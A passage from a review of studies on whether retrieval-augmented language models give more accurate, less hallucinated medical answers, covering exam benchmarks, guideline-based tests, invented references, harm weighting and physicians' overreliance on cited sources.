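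Switching from general to medical documents raised GPT-3.5's score more on research questions than on exam questions. On PubMedQA, it scored 36.7% without retrieval, 57.4% with general documents and 68.5% with medical documents. On the licensing exam, the scores were 61.5%, 63.6% and 67.0%. General documents added about 21 points on PubMedQA, although Wikipedia had lowered GPT-3.5's score on that set in MIRAGE. Something other than the source abstracts must have helped, but it is not clear what.

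For MEDITRON and PMC-LLaMA, 15 of the 20 accuracy figures Li and Zhu report match those in MIRAGE to within 0.1 points, even though they describe a different retriever, a different prompt and a quarter as many passages. The results for those two models should therefore not count as independent confirmation. Li and Zhu also report that retrieval improved medical knowledge in a contest between written answers judged by GPT-4. But in their table, the knowledge rating falls with retrieval from 1,062 to 696 for GPT-4o and from 1,346 to 896 for GPT-3.5, which contradicts the claim unless a lower rating is better on that scale.

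#### Cardiology questions

The largest gain in a model's overall score comes from a test in cardiology. In *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 449 questions from an American College of Cardiology self-assessment programme. Each model rewrote the question as a search query and received up to 15 passages from a collection of 109 guidelines and consensus documents and 14 textbooks.

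All 14 models improved, nine of them significantly. The table shows five.

| Model | No retrieval | With retrieval | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 57.5% | +32.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.0% | 72.6% | +23.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6% | 86.0% | +9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 84.9% | +4.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.9% | 88.1% | +1.2 |

Retrieval raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from just below the programme's user average of about 78% to well above it. The gains for GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were not statistically significant.

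The questions are behind a paywall, and the researchers searched the web for the opening words of each one to check for leaks. The models are therefore less likely to have memorised the answers, which is an advantage over the public exam sets in the other studies.

Llama's gain of 32.6 points is less impressive than it looks because, without retrieval, the model tended to answer "A" whatever the question and scored about what guessing among four options would give. With retrieval, it stopped doing so. Tarabanis and colleagues count this as a benefit of retrieval, which is fair if a developer would otherwise use the model the same way they did. But a better prompt might have fixed the problem without any documents.

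### Why the tests disagree

A model's starting accuracy explains much of the pattern. The earlier formula for the net change implies that a model with accuracy a improves only if the share of its wrong answers that retrieval corrects is more than a/(1 − a) times the share of its right answers that retrieval spoils. For Llama 3.1 8B in the cardiology test, that factor is 0.33, so retrieval could spoil right answers at nearly three times the rate at which it corrected wrong ones and still break even. For DeepSeek R1, the factor is 6.6, so retrieval must correct wrong answers at more than 6.6 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. This higher threshold for strong models fits GPT-5.4's losses with ordinary retrieval. Patel and colleagues also report that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained little or nothing from retrieval in one study of radiation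 oncology.

But weaker models sometimes gain less from retrieval than stronger ones. In Nourbakhsh and colleagues' exam tests, retrieval lowered small models' scores more than large models' scores. Li and Zhu tested Qwen2.5 models of six sizes and found that the benefit of retrieval grew slightly with size. Larger models already contain more knowledge, so retrieval has less to add, but they are also better at picking out the useful passage. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much of the retrieved text is relevant.

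Whether retrieval raises the share of correct answers depends on how closely the document collection matches the questions. Patel and colleagues found the largest gains where the collection was authoritative and narrow. In one study, retrieval from a single European guideline on acute coronary syndrome raised the share of correct answers from 78.9% to 94.7% for DeepSeek R1 and from 71.1% to 92.1% for GPT-4o. These percentages are consistent with a test of 38 questions, which would make the gains six and eight questions. At the other extreme, with 30 million PubMed abstracts and 2,000 hospital cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better without retrieval.

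The cardiology store falls somewhere in between. Many of its guidelines come from the American College of Cardiology, which also runs the self-assessment programme, so the passages and the official answers are likely to agree. PubMed and a general exam set have no such shared source. A developer needs to know whether users' questions are more like the cardiology questions or the general exam questions. A chatbot for the public will mostly get questions like those in the general exam.

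Prompts also differ, and they can matter as much as the documents. Patel and colleagues found that small changes in wording or format routinely shifted accuracy by 5 to 15 points. Tarabanis and colleagues asked for the letter before the explanation, so most models answered before reasoning in writing. With retrieval, each model first worked through the question to write a search query, and then received a different prompt. Some of the improvement may come from those steps. DeepSeek R1 always reasons before answering, which could be one reason it improved so little.

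Li and Zhu measured the effect of the prompt while keeping the retrieved passages the same. GPT-3.5 scored 64.5% on the licensing exam when it answered at once and 67.3% when it reasoned and revised. This 2.8-point difference is about half of what retrieval added on the same questions. Xiong and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning both with and without retrieval, so their comparison isolates the effect of the passages better than the cardiology comparison does.

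The studies also disagree on how accurate the models are without retrieval. On US licensing exam questions, Nourbakhsh and colleagues report 83.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 64.7% in the earlier test of follow-up queries. They report 81.9% for Qwen2.5-72B, while Li and Zhu report 55.6% for the same model. Gaps of 19 and 26 points are too large to be chance on sets of this size, so the prompts or the scoring must differ. An inaccurate baseline distorts the measured effect of retrieval, which looks harmful if the baseline is too high and useful if it is too low. For Qwen2.5-72B, though, the two studies agree much more closely on the effect of retrieval than on the baseline score. Retrieval changed the model's score on that exam by between −0.3 and +3.9 points in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' study, depending on the document store, and by +1.3 points in Li and Zhu's.

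## Whether free-text answers contain fewer false claims and invented references

Unlike a multiple-choice answer, a written answer can contain several false sentences and cite references that do not exist. Most studies that counted these errors found fewer with retrieval, and some reductions were very large. But the largest came from narrow topics where the document store was almost certain to hold the answers, and in one study much of the improvement came from chatbots declining to answer.

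### Better references, slightly less accurate answers

*Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation* (Gilson, Ai and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on 100 questions from a public forum where people ask ophthalmologists about their eyes. The model answered each question twice, once without retrieval and once with ten passages retrieved from a collection of about 70,000 ophthalmology documents. About 98% of the documents were PubMed abstracts from ten specialist journals. The rest were 24 guidelines and some 1,500 articles from EyeWiki, an online encyclopedia written by ophthalmologists. This setup is fairly close to that of a developer who gives a model medical literature for answering patients' questions.

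The prompt asked for references, and the researchers looked up the first three in each answer.

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| References checked | 252 | 277 |
| Correct | 20.6% | 54.5% |
| Real, but with minor errors in the details | 34.1% | 26.7% |
| Invented | 45.3% | 18.8% |

Retrieval more than halved the share of invented references in GPT-3.5's answers, but 52 of 277, nearly one in five, still did not exist. The model took 173 references from the retrieved documents, so the other 104 presumably came from memory. All 52 invented references must be among those 104, which means that half of the references from memory were invented, about the same proportion as without retrieval. Retrieval seems to have helped by giving the model real references to copy, not by making its recall more reliable. Only 151 references were fully correct, so at least 22 of the 173 taken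 from the documents had errors. A developer could avoid both invented references and copying errors by having the program print references from its index instead of letting the model write them. Kim and colleagues also found untraceable references in answers from other models that had real documents in the prompt.

Ten health professionals (six medical students, three residents and one senior specialist) rated the answers to 30 of the questions from 1 to 5, without knowing which had used retrieval. Average accuracy fell from 3.52 to 3.23 with retrieval, a statistically significant drop (P = 0.03). Completeness fell from 3.47 to 3.27, though this drop could be due to chance. The rating for how well the references supported the answer rose from 1.85 to 2.49, still below the middle of the scale.

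Most of the loss in accuracy came from the ten questions about cataracts, where the average score fell by half a point. Scores for glaucoma hardly changed, and those for the retina were slightly higher with retrieval. Gilson and colleagues suggest that irrelevant passages made the answers worse, which is plausible, but ten questions per topic are too few to test the idea.

### A cancer website, Google or no documents

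*Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao, 2025) compares a specialised source with a general one more directly. The researchers built three kinds of chatbot, each in a GPT-3.5 and a GPT-4 version. The first searched the Cancer Information Service, a website for the public from Japan's National Cancer Center. The second used the top ten Google results, and the third had no documents. Every chatbot received the same 62 questions in Japanese. The cancer website covered the topics of 31 questions. The other 31 came from common concerns on Yahoo! Answers, and the researchers checked that the cancer website did not cover them.

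An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained an invented name or term, incorrect information, or an unsupported claim that could cause medical harm. For example, when asked which mushroom works best against cancer, GPT-4 recommended turkey tail both without documents and with Google's results. The table shows how many questions each chatbot answered and how many of those answers contained a hallucination.

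| Source and model | Covered questions answered | With a hallucination | Other questions answered | With a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer website, GPT-4 | 22 of 31 | 0 | 0 of 31 | – |
| Cancer website, GPT-3.5 | 30 of 31 | 2 (7%) | 0 of 31 | – |
| Google, GPT-4 | 14 of 31 | 2 (14%) | 16 of 31 | 6 (38%) |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 28 of 31 | 3 (11%) | 22 of 31 | 11 (50%) |
| No documents, GPT-4 | 31 of 31 | 12 (39%) | 31 of 31 | 11 (35%) |
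| No documents, GPT-3.5 | 31 of 31 | 15 (48%) | 31 of 31 | 10 (32%) |

The percentages here are shares of the answers given. Nishisako and colleagues instead divide by all questions, including those a chatbot declined, so a chatbot can lower its hallucination rate by declining more often. On that measure, GPT-4 with Google hallucinated on 19% of the questions that the cancer website did not cover, compared with 35% without documents. But it answered only about half of those questions, and its answers were no more reliable than those it gave without documents. On the same questions, GPT-3.5 did worse with Google than without it, though the numbers are small.

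On the covered questions, hallucinations were much less common with either source than with no documents. They appeared in 2 of 52 answers with the cancer website and 5 of 42 with Google, a small difference that could easily be due to chance. Nishisako and colleagues report a much larger difference, with the odds of a hallucination 9.4 times as high with Google (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 17.5). Their model adjusts for coverage, but this figure is almost the same as the raw odds ratio for all answers, which include Google's answers to questions that the cancer chatbots declined. On the covered questions alone, the raw odds ratio is about 3.4.

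The grading was also fairly weak. The abstract describes two independent reviewers, but according to the methods section, one clinician classified the answers and consulted a colleague about unclear ones. The colleague had long worked on cancer information at the center that runs the website.

### The cost of declining to answer

The cancer chatbots avoided hallucinations partly by giving fewer answers. Without documents, GPT-4 gave 23 answers with a hallucination and 39 without one. With the cancer website, it gave none with a hallucination and 22 without one. Adding the website therefore prevented 23 bad answers but lost 17 acceptable ones, which is worthwhile if the harm from a bad answer is at least 0.74 times (17/23) the benefit of an acceptable one. Using Google's results instead prevented 15 bad answers and also lost 17 acceptable ones, so the threshold is 1.13 (17/15). Bad cancer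 advice is probably harmful enough to pass both thresholds, but a wrong answer to a low-stakes question, such as where to park at the hospital, might not be.

GPT-4 wrongly declined nine of the 31 questions that the cancer website covered, while GPT-3.5 declined only one. Nishisako and colleagues suspect faults in the search or in their indexing of the pages. The standard prompt told the models to answer from the supplied text and to say when they did not know. When given no text, both models answered all 62 questions, so the instruction alone did not make them decline.

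A developer can also decide in advance which questions a system should decline. In Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*, GPT-3.5 first sorts each question from a patient or caregiver into one of three groups:

- factual questions, which the system answers with quotations from a patient education website;
- questions about lifestyle and self-care, which it answers the same way after advising the user to see a professional;
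- risky questions and those outside the website's scope, such as which drugs to take, which get a fixed reply that declines to answer.

The classifier recognised all 26 questions that it should have declined, but it put only 65% of the others in the right group. With only 26 questions to decline, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 11%. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions and suggested the initial labels, so real patients' questions may be harder to sort.

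### Guidelines as the document store

The largest fall in hallucinations comes from a German test on oral cancer. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 questions to cover a 156-page national guideline and asked five models to answer them with and without access to it. The retriever combined keyword search with search by meaning, re-ranked the results and kept five passages. Its recall, measured against the guideline sections that the answers came from, was 92%.

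Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, judged the answers without being told which had used the guideline. It flagged a hallucination if an answer contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or made up specific details. It also rated accuracy from 1 to 5.

| Model | Answers with a hallucination, no guideline | Answers with a hallucination, with guideline | Change in accuracy rating |
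|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | +0.36 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | +0.94 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | +0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | +0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% | +0.30 |
| All five | 42% | 4% | +0.64 |

Strong models usually gain little from retrieval on exams. The accuracy ratings fit that pattern, since DeepSeek and GPT-5 did not improve significantly. But the number of GPT-5 answers with hallucinations fell from 14 in 50 to 2. One wrong detail is enough for a whole answer to count as hallucinated, but it may lower the answer's accuracy rating by only a point.

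Part of the 42% probably comes from the design of the test. Models were prompted to give recommendation grades where possible, and 17 of the 50 questions were about the strength of a recommendation or its evidence. A model without the guideline has to recall the grade or guess it, and a wrong grade contradicts the reference answer even if the treatment advice is sound.

Answer length is a less likely explanation. Answers written with the guideline averaged 264 words, compared with 484 without it, and longer answers were more likely to contain a hallucination. But the reduction in hallucinations was still large after the researchers adjusted for length. The hallucination rate also fell from 32% to 1% on 25 further questions about the same guideline, and from 40% to 4% on 20 questions about a guideline on jaw necrosis.

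The human ratings are harder to interpret. In the first round, three surgeons flagged hallucinations in 1.3% to 10.0% of the answers from the four open-weight models without the guideline, depending on the model, while the model judge flagged 26% to 64%. In a second round of 650 answers, the surgeons flagged 16.5% and the judge 18.2%, so the surgeons seem to have applied a different standard. Even with the citations removed, they could tell 98.5% of the time whether an answer had used the guideline. Vollmer and colleagues therefore give the human ratings little weight. The judge is not fully independent either, because the researchers had checked it against the same surgeons. Its mistakes also become part of the error rate, as a verifier's do.

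The first round also compared two systems that used GPT-5, one with the guideline and the other, ConsensusGPT, with a search of the broader scientific literature. The surgeons flagged 11 of 150 answers from the guideline system and 17 of 150 from ConsensusGPT, and rated their accuracy 3.80 and 3.50 respectively. Both differences could be chance, so having the guideline was not clearly better than searching the literature, even for questions about the guideline itself.

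#### Stroke and carotid stenosis

Specialists also judged the answers in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025), which used two German guidelines, on acute stroke and on narrowing of the carotid artery. A neuroradiologist and a neurologist rated answers to 85 questions without knowing which model had written them. They called an answer "wrong" if it contained false information, missed the question, left out something critical or could be dangerous. This category is broader than hallucination, but it includes omissions, which many studies ignore.

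With retrieval, the share of correct answers from GPT-4o-mini, the only model also tested without it, rose from 20.0% to 57.6%. Its share of wrong answers fell from 32.9% to 15.3%, but this drop was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model with retrieval, still answered 10.6% of the questions wrongly.

One of the researchers then traced the cause of each of the 50 wrong answers the four models gave with retrieval. In 40 cases, the search had failed to supply the right text. In some passages, for example, carotid artery surgery was confused with stenting, and some tables had become unreadable when the program converted the guideline to text. In eight cases, the model had misread a good passage or gone beyond it, and in two the question was unclear. A better search might have prevented some of these errors. In a separate test with 384 generated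 questions, BM25 put the right passage in the top five 82.0% of the time, compared with 74.7% for the method Vach and colleagues used, though the difference could be due to chance.

#### Contrast media

Retrieval eliminated hallucinations completely in only one of these guideline tests, *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* (Wada, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 100 artificial cases about iodine-based contrast media, which are liquids that make blood vessels and organs show up better on scans. A radiologist judged the answers without knowing their source. Llama 3.2 11B, a small model that a hospital can run on its own computers, hallucinated in 8% of cases without retrieval and in none with it.

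Some of the errors that retrieval corrected could have affected care. For a three-year-old weighing 15 kg, the model suggested a total dose of 5 to 10 mL without retrieval. With retrieval, it suggested 22.5 to 30 mL, based on the child's weight.

Zero hallucinations in 100 cases is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Wada and colleagues use "zero hallucinations" to mean an absence of clinically dangerous misinformation, so the answers could still contain other errors. Three commercial models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) had no hallucinations without retrieval, and the radiologist ranked all three above Llama with retrieval. The cases were therefore too easy to show whether retrieval would help a better model.

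### A broader system with a fact filter

*Enhancing Large Language Models for Improved Accuracy and Safety* (2025) covers more of medicine. Its system, Med-RISE, searches a collection of 60,000 PubMed articles, textbooks, StatPearls, guidelines and Wikipedia, and searches Google for pages from 200 approved websites. The model summarises the results and drafts an answer. It then splits the answer into claims, removes those that outside sources contradict, and applies 24 safety rules.

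The researchers asked four models to reason step by step through 800 questions, 200 from each of four multiple-choice sets. Two physicians looked for hallucinations in the reasoning, and a senior physician settled disagreements. Hallucinations included false and unverifiable statements, as well as reasoning that contradicted itself, the supplied information or the instructions.

| Model | Reasoning with a hallucination, model alone | Reasoning with a hallucination, Med-RISE |
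|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.3% | 22.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.3% | 38.6% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 67.3% | 55.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 78.6% | 60.6% |

These are good results for a general medical system, but retrieval is only one possible cause. The query rewriting, summary, fact filter and safety rules all changed at the same time, and the researchers did not test them separately.

The hallucination rate may also provide little information beyond the exam score. In all eight conditions, physicians found hallucinations at a rate 1.6 to 6.6 percentage points higher than the share of questions the model got wrong. The largest improvements for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were again on questions from PubMed abstracts, where GPT-4's hallucination rate fell by 22 points, compared with 8 points on questions from the US licensing exam.

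### Tests where retrieval did not help

Results were worse in a test on general health questions. In *Does Domain-Specific Retrieval Augmented Generation Help LLMs Answer Consumer Health Questions?*, Fensore, Carrillo-Larco and colleagues (2025) tested four open-source models on questions from the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases, which are part of MedQuAD, a public set of health questions and answers. The models consistently did better without retrieval, both on similarity to a reference answer and in qualitative assessments.

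Precision among the top five passages was 0.15, so the search found fewer than one relevant passage per question on average. How poor that is depends on how many relevant passages the store held for each question. If it held only one, a perfect search would score 0.20.

Similarity scores are also weak evidence about false claims. Fensore and colleagues found retrieval competitive with the models alone on agreement with scientific consensus and on reducing harm, which are closer to what patients need. Their study is therefore better evidence that retrieval did not help than that it made answers less true.

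Poor passages can also mislead a model. In *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (2024), models answered health questions with passages from Google. On one set of questions, four of the models did worse with the passages than without them, but in another test, one model's score rose from 0.36 to more than 0.70. When all the passages gave the correct answer, the models rarely failed.

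#### A guideline that did not help

Retrieving from the relevant guideline does not always improve accuracy. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* (Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues, 2025) tested models on which dental patients need antibiotics to prevent endocarditis, a dangerous heart infection. The document store contained only the 2021 American Heart Association guideline, which the researchers had used to write the questions. Compared with their earlier study, retrieval lowered accuracy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and left GPT-4o unchanged at 78.6%.

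This is weak evidence that retrieval does harm, because the test had only 28 true-or-false questions, each worth 3.6 percentage points, and neither drop was significant. When the prompt also told the models that they were experienced dentists, Gemini did slightly better with retrieval and only Claude did worse. Mourão and Juliasse (2026) argue in *Re*, a letter to the journal, that such results depend on the whole set-up, including the prompt and the search settings.

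The scoring may also have penalised caution, because answers that expressed uncertainty or declined to choose counted as wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 42.1% with retrieval, worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and gave the same answer in all five runs to 96.4% of the questions. It may often have said that the passages were not enough to answer the question. Such answers would have scored well on a hallucination count like the one for the cancer chatbots.

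Rewthamrongsris and colleagues offer two other explanations. The guideline is well known, so large models probably learned its content in training. It also puts much of its essential information, such as antibiotic regimens, in tables, which may have made that information harder to retrieve.

### Narrow questions and broad ones

The rates in these studies cannot be meaningfully averaged. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* found only five empirical studies among its 21 sources and did not pool them, partly because the studies defined hallucination differently. In the table, the cancer chatbot figures are again shares of the answers given.

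| Study and model | Store | Questions | Raters | Measure | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilson and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 70,000 ophthalmology documents | 100 from the public | The researchers | Invented references | 45.3% | 18.8% |
| The same | The same | 30 of the 100 | 10 health professionals | Accuracy, 1 to 5 | 3.52 | 3.23 |
| Nishisako and colleagues, GPT-4 | Cancer website | 62 on cancer | 1 clinician, with a second for unclear cases | Answers with a hallucination | 37% | 0%, with 65% of questions declined |
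| The same | Google | The same | The same | The same | 37% | 27%, with 52% of questions declined |
| Vollmer and colleagues, five models | Oral cancer guideline | 50 on the guideline | Claude Sonnet 5 | Answers with a hallucination | 42% | 4% |
| Vach and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Two neurovascular guidelines | 85 on the guidelines | 2 specialists | Wrong answers | 32.9% | 15.3% |
| Wada and colleagues, Llama 3.2 11B | Guidance on contrast media | 100 artificial cases | 1 radiologist | Answers with a hallucination | 8% | 0% |
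| *Enhancing Large Language Models for Improved Accuracy and Safety*, GPT-4 | Mixed medical texts and approved websites | 800 multiple-choice | 2 physicians, with a third for disagreements | Reasoning with a hallucination | 35.3% | 22.5% |
| Fensore and colleagues, four models | Domain-specific collection | Consumer health questions | Automatic measures, a model judge and clinicians | Overall quality | Better | Worse |
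| Rewthamrongsris and colleagues, GPT-4o | Endocarditis guideline | 28 true-or-false | Answer key | Correct answers | 78.6% | 78.6% |

Retrieval did best where the questions were narrow and the collection held a document written to answer them. It did worse on the public's questions, whether it drew on a large body of literature or the open web. Gilson and colleagues and Kim and colleagues ran the two tests closest to a patient asking a question of the medical literature, and in both, answers became somewhat less accurate with retrieval. Both patterns have exceptions. The endocarditis guideline did not help, and *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a public-health system that cut hallucinations by more than 40% using several sources of evidence.

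Search quality probably explains much of the pattern. A 156-page guideline has few wrong passages to retrieve and usually states its recommendation outright. With millions of abstracts, many more passages look relevant but don't answer the question, and a model may have to combine several studies to reach a recommendation. This would help explain why search did so much better with the oral cancer guideline than in Kim and colleagues' evaluation, although the two studies measured search quality differently.

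The guideline tests also favour retrieval, because their reference answers come from the document in the retrieval store. Without retrieval, a model that follows an American guideline may lose marks on a test based on a German one. This is fair for a hospital that wants its staff to follow the tested guideline, but it is a weaker test of whether answers are medically true.

The benefit to the public therefore depends on how many of their questions the document store covers. Using Google, GPT-4 hallucinated in 14% of its answers to the covered cancer questions and 38% of its answers to the others. If a fifth of its answers were on covered topics, the overall rate would be about 33%, close to the 36% expected without any documents for the same mix.

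## What happens when people act on unchecked medical answers

Two systems with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm, because an error hurts someone only if it is serious, the reader doesn't notice it, and the reader then acts on it. Retrieval may affect each of these conditions differently.

### From errors to harm

A simple way to estimate harm is to calculate the following for each kind of error and add up the results:

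expected harm = number of errors × share that readers act on × severity

Suppose a developer compares a plain chatbot with a retrieval system that cites its sources, and scores each error by the harm it causes if the reader acts on it. The figures here are invented. A minor error, such as recommending a weaker cream for a rash, scores 1 point, and a serious one, such as leaving out the ibuprofen warning for people who have had stomach ulcers, scores 20.

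| System | Kind of error | Errors per 1,000 answers | Share acted on | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | Minor | 90 | 50% | 45 |
| Plain chatbot | Serious | 10 | 30% | 60 |
| Retrieval with citations | Minor | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Retrieval with citations | Serious | 10 | 70% | 140 |

The retrieval system makes 40 errors and the chatbot makes 100, but both make the same number of serious errors. The retrieval system's expected harm is higher, at 155 points compared with 105, because its citations reassure readers and more readers act on the serious errors. It would be safer than the chatbot only if readers acted on fewer than 45% of its serious errors.

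Real systems can also rank differently depending on which errors a test counts. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harmful statements and harmful omissions separately, with lower scores being better. GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus on statements (0.09 against 0.16) but worse on omissions (1.13 against 0.79). Opus also did the scoring, which may have biased the results towards its own answers.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) weighted errors by severity. Its 100 cases came from written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated many possible actions from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly needed). A system made a severe error if it recommended or omitted an action and all three physicians considered that choice severely harmful.

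Advice from 20 language models and four commercial retrieval tools for clinicians could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so counting only false claims would have missed most of them. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so it may be worse than following imperfect advice.

These rates probably overstate the danger, since they apply only if a doctor follows the advice exactly and adds nothing to it. The automatic grader was also strict and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it.

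The four retrieval tools had the lowest rates of severe error and, as a group, outscored the four best general models. This is some of the better evidence for medical retrieval, but the documents may not explain the whole difference, because the tools also have carefully written instructions and perhaps other features that general models lack. In the dermatology test by Kim and colleagues, for instance, retrieval did not reduce the number of severe diagnoses that a small model missed.

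Unsafe answers to patients are also fairly common, at least from older models. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study in which four models gave unsafe responses to 5% to 13% of 222 patient questions. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* found that retrieval improved accuracy in neurology, but some answers were still potentially harmful.

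### Accurate sentences that mislead

An answer can mislead a patient even if every sentence in it is true. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that retrieval systems often produce such answers. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Patients look up medical information to make decisions, such as whether to have an operation.
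2. Their questions often contain an assumption or a slant. Someone who asks for the symptoms of a condition assumes that the condition exists.
3. The system takes the question literally and selects sources and facts that fit the slant.
4. It separates those facts from their context, such as how rare a complication is.
5. Patients draw conclusions from what an answer leaves out, and citations make the answer look well founded.

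If all five hold, a patient can come away with a false belief from an answer that scores perfectly on both factuality and faithfulness.

Wong and colleagues tested the third and fourth premises with 178 queries to Google's AI Overview and the search engine Perplexity. They entered the name of each of 13 conditions whose existence doctors dispute, then asked for its symptoms. They also asked why each of 28 procedures is safe, why it is dangerous, and what its complications are. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and the researchers checked a sample and settled unclear cases.

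| | Google AI Overview | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the dispute when asked about the condition by name | 100% | 100% |
| Mentions the dispute when asked for the symptoms | 56% | 69% |
| Overlap between the sources for "safe" and "dangerous" | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Says how common the complications are | 4% | 5% |
| Mentions the benefits when asked for complications | 6% | 10% |

The overlap is the number of web pages cited in both answers divided by the number cited in either. Two answers that each cite seven pages and share two of them have an overlap of 2/12, or 0.17.

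Google's answer to a question about whether to have a double mastectomy for cancer left out context that could affect the decision. Google said that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer's return. According to the cited source, however, removing both breasts prevents cancer no better than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with certain genetic mutations.

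The results support the third and fourth premises for these two products, at least as they worked at the time. The fifth is less well supported because the study included no patients and so did not measure what anyone came to believe.

Retrieval may not be the cause of the one-sided answers. An ordinary web search for "why is hysterectomy dangerous" would also return pages about the dangers, and a chatbot without retrieval might give an equally one-sided answer. Wong and colleagues say that a classic search engine is currently the better choice, but they tested neither a search engine nor a model without retrieval.

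They also consider the objection that a system should simply answer the question, since a patient who asks about complications may already know the benefits. They reply that people tend to search for health information that confirms what they already believe, and that even good health literacy does not fully prevent this. This is a reason to add a sentence on how rare a complication is, which would take an informed reader little time to read.

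### Whether citations protect the reader

Citations let readers check an answer only if they open the sources and can judge them. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment, people spent more time on their first answer when it had references. But invalid links among those references did not significantly affect their trust in the answer, so there was no evidence that people had noticed the invalid links.

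Citations also raised trust in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), in which 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions each and rated the replies. Randomly chosen citations lowered trust, which suggests that some people looked at them. A warning label may make readers more cautious, though the effect seems small. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people gave health information an average trust score of 3.82 out of 5 when it was labelled as coming from AI and 4.04 when it was labelled as coming from a human professional.

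#### Physicians who read the sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested whether citations protect experts. They built CORA, a retrieval system for dermatology that searches guidelines, a textbook and case reports. In their study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the physician:

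1. chose an answer without help;
2. saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and judged whether each passage supported the answer;
3. kept or changed the original answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table covers the cases where only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw none |
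|---|---|---|
| CORA was right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong: physician gave up a correct answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When citations seemed supportive, physicians made much better use of good advice but resisted bad advice much less. In the invented example, raising the share of serious errors that readers act on from 30% to 70% was enough to make the more accurate system more harmful. The rise here, from 8% to 65%, is larger, but it is based on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not vary the citations at random, so physicians may have found them convincing when they were already unsure of their answer.

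The gain in accuracy is also hard to attribute to CORA. Every physician answered first without help and then with CORA, so some of the improvement could come from thinking about the question twice. No group saw CORA's answer without citations, and no group used ordinary reference works instead.

A passage can support a false claim if it is outdated or follows a different guideline, so Chanda and colleagues are not quite right that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. Some of the physicians may have read the passage correctly and still ended up with the wrong answer. Telling doctors to read their sources carefully would not prevent this mistake.

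Retrieval did better when the study tested models on their own, without physicians. CORA raised GPT-5's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points on exam questions, but by 3.4 points on case reports published after the model's training. For Gemma 3, the weakest model, the gains were 8.6 and 22.7 points. This fits the idea that retrieval is most useful for information a model has not learned. However, the comparison included only the questions for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, which were fewer than half of the total.

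### Trials with the public and with physicians

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, then named the conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups had to consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). People in the fourth used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

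When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did just as well at choosing what to do, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used the models.

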